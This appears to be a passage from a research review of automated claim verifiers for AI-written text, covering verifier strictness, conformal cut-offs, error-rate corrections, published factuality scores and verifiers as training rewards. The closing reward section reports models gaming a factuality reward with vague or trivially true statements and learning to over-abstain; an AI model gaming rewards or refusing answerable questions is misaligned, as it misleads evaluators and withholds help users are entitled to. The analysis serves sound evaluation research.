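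The ranking also depends on the share of claims that are unsupported, which was about a third in this test. If it were only 5%, and each verifier kept the same recall and specificity, AttrScore-3B would rank above DeBERTa-NLI until *c* reached about 28, because there would be few unsupported claims to wrongly accept and many supported ones to wrongly reject. A developer who chooses a strict verifier using a test with many unsupported claims may therefore reject far more supported claims than expected when most claims are supported.

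Three of the verifiers, AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI, also gave continuous scores, so Goo and colleagues could compare them without their usual cut-offs. A randomly chosen supported pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one 88%, 87% and 90% of the time, respectively, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The verifiers were therefore about equally good at separating the two classes, yet at their usual cut-offs their recall was 0.90, 0.46 and 0.25. Much of the difference in strictness came from the choice of cut-off. With a lower one, DeBERTa-NLI could accept many more supported claims, but it would also accept more unsupported ones.

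Rewording a prompt can have a similar effect. On 802 other SciFact pairs, AttrScore-3B had a recall of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.48 with the prompt that Goo and colleagues adopted, compared with 0.87 and 0.72 with a standard alternative. They kept the more lenient prompt because they considered losing a genuine citation worse than an extra review.

Goo and colleagues then applied all five verifiers to the same answers to scientific questions. Four open models had written the answers, with and without the prompting methods of two literature-review systems. The measured share of unsupported citations rose from about 3% with the most lenient verifier to about 18% with the strictest. They attribute much of the increase to false rejections.

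Different cut-offs don't explain all the disagreement between verifiers. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, AttrScore-3B flagged 13 as unsupported, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa-NLI 53. If the verifiers ranked the sentences in the same order, DeBERTa-NLI would have flagged every sentence that GPT-4o did. Judging by the agreement figures, it flagged only 11 of those 20.

The same verifier can also be much stricter on one kind of text than on another. DeBERTa-NLI rejected three quarters of the supported claims in SciFact but flagged only 18% of all sentences in this sample. Recall measured on one dataset is therefore a poor basis for correcting a rate published for another.

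### How a conformal threshold works

Instead of estimating probabilities, a developer can choose a cut-off that catches a set share of unsupported claims. Goo and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that takes the cut-off from labelled examples. It has four steps:

1. Collect *n* claims that people have labelled unsupported, and run the verifier to get a support score for each.
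2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the share of unsupported claims to catch, multiply it by *n* + 1 and round up to a whole number *k*.
4. Use the *k*-th score as the cut-off, and flag every new claim that scores at or below it.

Suppose nine unsupported claims score 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70. For an 80% catch rate, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.55, so the program flags every claim that scores 0.55 or less.

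This works because the score of a new unsupported claim of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of ten places: below all nine scores, between two adjacent ones, or above them all. In eight of those places, it is at or below the eighth-lowest score, so the chance of catching the claim is 80%. Tied scores can only raise that chance. The scores don't have to be calibrated or follow any particular distribution.

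The extra 1 in *n* + 1 matters most for small samples. With 25 labelled examples and a target of 90%, a cut-off set at the score below which 90% of the examples fell caught only 85% of new unsupported claims, while the conformal rule caught 92%. With about 200 examples, the two methods gave nearly the same result. The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of examples, so a single set can produce a cut-off that catches less than the target.

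The method doesn't limit false rejections, because step 1 uses no supported claims. Suppose nine supported claims score 0.35, 0.50, 0.52, 0.60, 0.72, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. A cut-off of 0.55 flags three of them. Raising the target from 80% to 90% moves the cut-off to 0.70, which flags four.

A developer who is more worried about over-strictness could set the threshold from the supported claims instead. To leave at least 80% of supported claims unflagged, the program takes the second-lowest of the nine supported scores, 0.50, and flags only claims that score below it. The chance of flagging a new supported claim is then at most two in ten. This threshold would catch seven of the nine unsupported examples, but the method no longer guarantees any particular catch rate. Goo and colleagues did not test this version.

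The guarantee also requires the new unsupported claims to resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues calibrated their cut-off on 1,375 mismatched pairs from QASA, a set of questions about research papers. In each pair, the passage came from the right paper but didn't support the answer. The cut-off was set to catch 90% of such pairs, and it caught 90% of the held-out ones. It caught only 37% of the 71 unsupported pairs from SciFact (95% confidence interval 26% to 48%).

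This is because the QASA pairs were easier to recognise as unsupported. Their average score was 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the SciFact pairs, in which the passage discusses the claim's subject but contradicts the claim. Real citation errors probably fall between the two in difficulty.

Raising the cut-off from 0.42 to 0.83 restored the 90% catch rate on the SciFact pairs, but the verifier would have flagged about 46% of the citations in the AI-written answers, compared with between 2% and 6% at the original cut-off. Unless a very large share of those citations were unsupported, most of the flags would be false rejections. Changing the cut-off cannot solve this problem when supported and unsupported claims get similar scores. Solving it requires a verifier that separates them better or a human review of the flagged claims.

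Goo and colleagues advise anyone using the method to label at least 200 flagged citations from the system being checked and recalculate the cut-off. Taken literally, this would leave out the unsupported citations that the old cut-off missed, because every flagged citation scores at or below it. A random sample avoids the problem but takes far more work. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 unsupported ones means labelling about 4,000.

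### What loosening costs

In the five-verifier comparison, moving from GPT-4o's balance of errors to AttrScore-3B's would mean accepting 60 more supported claims and 27 more unsupported ones. As a rough guide, that is worthwhile only if the harm from a false acceptance is less than about 2.2 times the benefit of a correct one.

A system can make far fewer false acceptances if it checks the claims it accepts against the evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) tested panels of three model judges on 190 SciFact claims that the evidence contradicts. Without seeing the evidence, one panel accepted 40 of them (21%). Checking every accepted claim against the evidence reduced this to three. A panel of larger models accepted 44 without the evidence, and checking reduced this to two.

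Some judges accept so few false claims that there is room to loosen them. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), a study of models that learn from a stream of claims, used two small models as judges. They accepted only 5.9% and 4.0% of false claims that contradicted known facts, but they also rejected many true claims.

Other models already answer too readily. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave two open models small tables with one relevant value missing. The instructions said a missing value meant "unknown, not false", prohibited assumptions and allowed one request for the value. Qwen3-32B gave a firm answer without requesting the value in 33 of 512 responses (6.4%). In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that the missing value could change the answer, then treated the value as a no. Gemma 4 31B requested the value all 512 times.

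Measuring only accuracy would have missed some of these errors. In an earlier experiment with 64 cases, Qwen3-32B gave 21 firm answers that its evidence didn't support, and 11 of them happened to be right. A program that detected such answers and supplied the missing value corrected the 10 wrong ones and left the 11 correct ones unchanged.

A general instruction to be more accepting could cause more unsupported answers like these. However, Bronder's tasks were artificial, and the two models used different prompt formats, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary fact-checking.

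### Which remedies researchers have tested

Adjusting the cut-off has the most direct supporting evidence. Goo et al. and Moon both show that an external cut-off can control how often a system accepts or answers if the labelled examples resemble the new cases. Neither experiment involved an agent that searches the live web.

The method works only if the judge returns a useful score, and many judges return only a label. It also has to be applied to the part of the system that causes the abstentions. When Pavlíček and colleagues compared ten judges, the abstentions usually came from the judge rather than from a validation rule.

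Training a model to follow a threshold is less reliable so far. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with one fixed penalty produces a model suited to one threshold. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the easier threshold of 0.3. Training on four thresholds made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding a request for a brief reply made it answer 93% of questions at 0.75.

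Graded labels are still mainly a proposed remedy for over-strictness. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" form a "false trichotomy" that leaves out degrees of uncertainty. A verifier could instead report "probably true" or a probability, and readers could apply their own thresholds. But a probability is useful only if it is calibrated, and a new label doesn't necessarily change how a judge reads evidence. The judges in the Peerify audit had a label for partial support, and most of their over-strict errors came from using it. A reader learns more from "Partially Supported" than from Unknown, but the verdict is still wrong if the evidence supports the whole claim.

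Rechecking Unknown verdicts has been more promising, at least when the model gets new information. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, had GPT-5.5 judge each answer option in 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions as true, false or Unknown. If the model labelled any option Unknown, a program fetched definitions for that option from SNOMED CT, a dictionary of medical terms, and the model judged all of that question's options again. Accuracy across the options rose from 92.0% to 96.2%. In a test with 100 questions, judging again without the definitions raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

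The definitions may explain less of the gain than this comparison suggests. Of the 95 options that GPT-5.5 had first labelled Unknown, the second look corrected 64. Those corrections account for only 1.6 of the 4.2 percentage points gained, so the rest must have come from options that already had a true or false verdict. The printed prompt for the second look shows all the options together and requires exactly one to be true, so the model could reject an option because another fitted better. A fact-checking agent given a single claim has no alternatives to compare it with.

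Bronder more cleanly separated the effect of new information from that of a second attempt. After each of Qwen3-32B's 33 unsupported answers, the program continued the conversation in three ways that differed by a single character. The model withdrew all 33 answers when given a value that undermined them, and kept all 33 when given a supporting value or no information. But Bronder did not test the change that would correct over-strictness, from a premature Unknown to a supported verdict.

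Goo and colleagues tested another kind of second look, in which the program searches the other available passages for one that supports the claim. On QASA, a simple word-matching search ranked the correct passage first 69% of the time. In the AI-written answers, however, none of the available passages supported most of the genuinely flagged claims, so an agent would need to search more widely.

A second look that reopens only Unknown verdicts can remove false rejections, but it can also add false acceptances. Suppose it reopens 100 verdicts, and 40 of the claims are supported. If it accepts 30 of those 40 and six of the other 60, it gains 30 points and loses 6*c*, where *c* is the number of points lost per false acceptance. The second look is worthwhile if *c* is 3 but not if it is 9. If a test reports only how many Unknown verdicts were resolved, readers can't tell whether the second look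 was worthwhile.

Bronder's program for spotting unsupported answers also suggests a way to find unnecessary Unknown verdicts. The program tries every possible value of the missing entry and checks whether the correct answer changes. The same method could test whether any plausible value of a missing detail would make a claim false. If a passage confirms that a ferry carries bicycles free but doesn't name the captain, no captain's name could change the verdict, so the missing name is no reason to abstain. This check is easy to program for a table with a few permitted values. For an ordinary claim, a model would have to judge which values are plausible, and no experiment described here has tested whether it can.

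## What false rejections do to published factuality scores

When a verifier rejects a true claim, the error usually lowers the published score of the system that wrote the claim. A research assistant whose 100 statements are all true will score only 75% if the verifier's recall on true claims is 75%. Readers can't tell from the score alone that the missing 25 points are the verifier's errors.

### Nine research systems and their Unknown claims

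Wang and colleagues used their agent to score nine commercial deep research systems on 100 tasks each. A system's score is the share of checked statements labelled Right, so an Unknown verdict lowers it as much as a Wrong one. Unknown verdicts were 1.8 to 3.9 times as common as Wrong ones, depending on the system.

The published score is correct if none of the Unknown claims were true, and the last column gives the score if all of them were true. The counts are averages per report.

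| System | Statements | Unknown | Published score | Score if all Unknown claims were true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manus | 57.9 | 8.0 | 82.3% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 16.2 | 76.6% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 4.1 | 76.4% | 92.8% |
| OpenAI | 46.0 | 8.2 | 76.2% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.5 | 6.3 | 72.4% | 89.3–91.0% |
| Doubao | 80.8 | 17.2 | 69.5% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 47.2 | 12.6 | 61.8% | 88.5% |
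| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 16.4 | 60.7% | 89.2% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 16.1 | 58.9% | 85.2% |

(Qwen has two possible upper scores because its published counts of Right, Wrong and Unknown add up to slightly less than its total.)

All nine ranges overlap, so the Unknown claims could in principle reverse any ranking. But Perplexity would overtake Manus only if nearly all of Perplexity's Unknown claims were true and at most about a fifth of Manus's were. That is unlikely, since the same agent checked both systems on the same tasks.

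If the same share of each system's Unknown claims is true, Manus ranks first, Gemini second and Perplexity last, whatever that share is. OpenAI passes DeepSeek once the share exceeds 15%, and Claude passes Grok once it exceeds 58%. The gap between Manus and Perplexity shrinks from 23 points to 11 if all the Unknown claims are true.

The true scores are probably well below the upper ends of the ranges in the table. By the reviewer's count, the agent wrongly rejected at most 7.5% of the statements in the human study. At that rate, the nine systems' scores would be at most 7.5 points too low on average, while even the narrowest range, Manus's, is almost 14 points wide.

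These ranges assume that the Right and Wrong labels are correct. If 5% of Gemini's Right labels were mistaken, both ends of its range would fall by about four points. Mistaken Wrong labels would have the opposite effect, and the agent did sometimes answer Wrong when it had only failed to confirm part of a claim. The reports date from 2025, so the scores don't describe the companies' current products.

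Because Wrong verdicts are rare, Wang and colleagues conclude that weakly grounded claims are a greater risk than outright errors. They may be right, but some Unknown verdicts reflect the agent's own searches and standard of proof, and the table can't show how many.

Other benchmarks have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores research reports on seven dimensions. For two of them, GPT-5-mini checks claims against the report's own cited sources under a "strict support criterion", so false rejections can lower those two scores but not the other five.

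### Two verifiers on the same Reddit answers

Reddit Answers is a search feature that writes answers from users' comments on Reddit. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited it with 10,000 questions based on real posts. The researchers split some of the answers into single claims and had two verifiers, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (a version of MiniCheck) and GPT-4o-mini, check 2,000 of those claims.

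Each verifier checked a claim against three sets of comments: those the answer quoted, those it listed as sources without quoting, and the eight most similar unused comments from the same threads. A claim counted as unsupported only if none of the three sets supported it. The table shows how often the verifiers agreed.

| | GPT-4o-mini: unsupported | GPT-4o-mini: supported | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
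| MiniCheck: unsupported | 8.7% | 20.1% | 28.8% |
| MiniCheck: supported | 2.3% | 68.9% | 71.2% |
| Total | 11.0% | 89.0% | 100% |

An audit using only MiniCheck would have labelled more than a quarter of the claims unsupported, compared with about a ninth for one using only GPT-4o-mini. MiniCheck also flagged nearly four fifths of the claims that GPT-4o-mini flagged, so much of the difference could come from MiniCheck applying a stricter cut-off.

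The true rate may fall outside the range from 8.7%, the share both verifiers flagged, to 31.1%, the share at least one flagged. It could be below 8.7% if both verifiers miss support that is spread across several comments or heavily paraphrased, and above 31.1% if both accept claims that go beyond the comments. Goyal and colleagues therefore write that their measurements can't identify the true rate.

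The order of topics changed less between verifiers than the rates did. Finance had the highest share of unsupported claims under both, at 37.5% with MiniCheck and 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini. This is some evidence that the answers about finance were less well supported. However, financial claims may also contain more exact figures and conditions, which over-strict verifiers tend to reject.

### Correcting a rate for the verifier's errors

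If we know a verifier's recall and specificity, we can estimate the share of claims that are actually unsupported from the share it flagged. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Let *u* be the true share of unsupported claims, *r* the verifier's recall and *s* its specificity. The verifier correctly flags a share *su* of all claims and wrongly flags a share (1 − *r*)(1 − *u*). The total share it flags, *f*, is therefore

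*f* = *su* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *u*)

Solving for *u* gives

*u* = (*f* − (1 − *r*)) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

The numerator subtracts the share of claims that the verifier would flag if every claim were supported. The denominator measures how well the verifier separates supported from unsupported claims. If *r* + *s* equals 1, the verifier flags both kinds equally often, and *u* cannot be estimated from the flagged share.

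Suppose a verifier accepts 75% of supported citations (its recall) and flags 90% of unsupported ones (its specificity). If it flags 315 of 1,000 citations, the corrected share of unsupported citations is (0.315 − 0.25) / 0.65, or 10%. The verifier caught 90 of the 100 unsupported citations and wrongly flagged 225 of the 900 supported ones. The uncorrected figure of 31.5% would make unsupported citations look about three times as common as they are.

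Small errors in measured recall change the result substantially. The same 315 flags would imply that 2.5% of the citations were unsupported if the true recall were 70%, and 16.4% if it were 80%. A test on 100 supported claims is too small to distinguish these cases, because a measured recall of about 75% would have a margin of error of more than eight points in either direction.

A single accuracy figure isn't enough either. Goyal and colleagues cite a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 77.4% for MiniCheck on a standard test. If both are 77.4%, the correction reduces MiniCheck's 28.8% to 11%, almost exactly GPT-4o-mini's figure. But a recall of 71.2% and a specificity of 83.6% have the same average and give a corrected share of zero, while a recall of 85% and a specificity of 69.8% give 25%.

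When a verifier has the same recall and specificity for every system, the correction preserves the systems' order and widens the gaps between them. Suppose that Wang and colleagues' agent never accepts a false claim and has the same recall for all nine research systems. It labelled 82.3% of Manus's claims Right, and at most 96.2% can be true because the rest are labelled Wrong, so its recall must be at least 86%. Perplexity's true score can therefore be no higher than about 69%, well below the 85% in the table, and the gap between the two systems could be as large as 27 points.

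The gap widens because, with equal recall, the system with the most true claims also loses the most to false rejections. But recall depends on what the systems write. A system that gives many exact prices and dates may lose more of its true claims than one that writes in general terms.

### When the error rates come from other data

The correction can fail if recall and specificity were measured on a different kind of text. Applying Goo and colleagues' SciFact figures to their 300 cited sentences from AI-written answers gives impossible results. The third column shows the share of sentences that each verifier, given its recall on SciFact, should flag even if every sentence were supported.

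| Verifier | Share flagged | Expected minimum | Corrected unsupported share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AttrScore-3B | 4.3% | 10.2% | −14% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 54.0% | −126% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 17.7% | 75.2% | −261% |

A share can't be negative, so the error rates from SciFact don't apply to these sentences. The mismatch is greatest for DeBERTa-NLI, which accepted 82% of them. If a verifier accepts supported claims more often than unsupported ones, its recall is at least the share of all claims it accepts. DeBERTa-NLI's recall on these sentences must therefore have been at least 82%, compared with 25% on SciFact.

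One likely reason is that AI-written sentences often stay close to the wording of the passages they cite, which makes support easier to recognise. SciFact claims may require more inference from the verifier.

This weakens Goo and colleagues' argument that false rejections account for most of the difference between lenient and strict verifiers, because they cite the 25% recall as evidence. False rejections may still explain much of the difference, but that recall figure can't show how much.

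Their warning against comparing rates from different papers still holds even when the papers use the same verifier, because the rates also depend on the procedure. Goo and colleagues report that showing a verifier only the beginning of each cited passage inflates the unsupported rate severalfold.

The safest way to find the true rate is to have people label a random sample of the claims being scored. If about 10% are unsupported, 400 labels are enough to estimate that share to within three percentage points without a correction. The correction can save work when one verifier scores many systems, because a single labelled sample can serve all of them. This works only if the verifier makes errors at the same rates on each system's claims.

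### Factuality graders in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Some include a hallucination rate, the share of the model's claims that an automated grader judges false. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports how well its grader agreed with people.

The grader was a language model with web access that looked for major and minor errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. People independently judged the claims it had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than people did. As in Wang and colleagues' study, inspecting only the disagreements misses any mistakes that the grader and the people both made.

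OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for the older model o3. The 25% disagreement between the grader and people is hard to reconcile with such low rates, because two judges can disagree only about claims that at least one of them flags. If the grader flagged 4.5% of the claims, people would have had to flag at least 20.5% to disagree with it about 25% of the claims. But OpenAI found that the grader caught more errors than people did.

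The claims that people checked may therefore have included a far larger share of doubtful claims than typical gpt-5-thinking answers do. Or the 75% may count disagreements about how serious an error was. Either way, the figure doesn't measure the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers, and it doesn't separate false rejections from false acceptances.

The grader flagged only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims, so it can't have wrongly rejected more than that. If it was equally strict with o3, at least 8.2% of o3's claims were actually wrong. False rejections are therefore unlikely to explain gpt-5-thinking's advantage. The advantage also didn't come mainly from saying less, since gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per answer and o3 made 7.7.

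In a second test, OpenAI used o3 to check claims in answers to prompts from two public benchmarks and mark each claim true, false or unsure. The account of the results doesn't specify how "unsure" affects the error rate. Counting it as an error would raise the rate, just as Unknown lowers the scores of the nine research systems.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) generally advises against comparing its safety test scores directly with those in earlier cards, because graders, datasets and policies change over time. Factuality scores would have the same problem if their graders changed, so those in later cards may not be comparable with Astra's. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who criticised the Astra card for giving "barely any details" about its internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

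### Verifiers as training rewards

Developers also use verifiers to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program gives each a score called a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward comes from a verifier, a false rejection lowers the reward for a true statement, so training makes the model less likely to produce it.

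According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), programs that split a long answer into claims and check each one are too slow to supply rewards during training, and a language model that judges the whole answer without evidence is unreliable.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards that treat unconfirmed claims differently. The first, VeriScore, is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved web pages support, so a claim that the pages don't mention lowers the reward. The second is 1 if a verifier finds nothing in the answer that contradicts the retrieved pages and 0 otherwise, so a claim that the pages don't mention doesn't lower the reward.

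They trained the small model Qwen3-8B with each reward. The hallucination rate in the table is the share of claims in long answers that a separate verifier did not find supported. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares the quality of answers, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Hallucination rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Contradictions only | 37.5% | 53.9 |

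Both rewards reduced hallucinations, but VeriScore also made the answers much worse. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained with it wrote vaguer, more superficial text. A model can raise its VeriScore by adding irrelevant facts or sticking to trivially true statements. False rejections would also push it away from exact details, which are often the hardest claims to confirm.

But false rejections of unconfirmed claims can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues also tried a version of VeriScore that penalised only contradicted claims, and the AlpacaEval score still fell because the model produced true but less relevant statements. Part of the problem was evidently rewarding the share of good claims instead of judging the answer as a whole. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a VeriScore reward with extra terms for detail and relevance to prevent overly short answers.

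The contradiction-only reward also reduced the number of claims the model made. In biographies, the average fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number counted as correct barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model dropping uncertain claims and keeping reliable ones. That is probably true of most of the lost claims. However, the verifier counted any claim without support in ten retrieved passages as incorrect, so some of the lost claims may have been true but unconfirmed.

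The effect on short questions is easier to measure because the correct answers are known. The contradiction-only reward scores "I don't know" the same as a correct answer. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% of all questions to 27%, and correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the model had to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it had learned to withhold a few answers it could still get right.

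The reward for abstaining affects the balance between hallucination and abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) compares rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining. The negative reward led to more hallucinations, and the positive reward made models abstain too often. In *KnowRL* (2025), a positive reward for refusing to answer also led to more refusals and fewer errors.

An over-strict verifier makes answering less rewarding, so it could have a similar effect to a higher reward for abstaining. Suppose the model gains 1 point for an answer that the verifier accepts, loses 1 for an answer that it rejects, and gets 0 for "I don't know". With a perfect verifier, answering is worthwhile if the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. If the verifier has a recall of 75% and a specificity of 90%, the chance of being right must exceed 62%. If recall is below 50%, as GPT-4o's was on SciFact, the model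 loses points on average even on questions it is certain to get right, so it does best by never answering.
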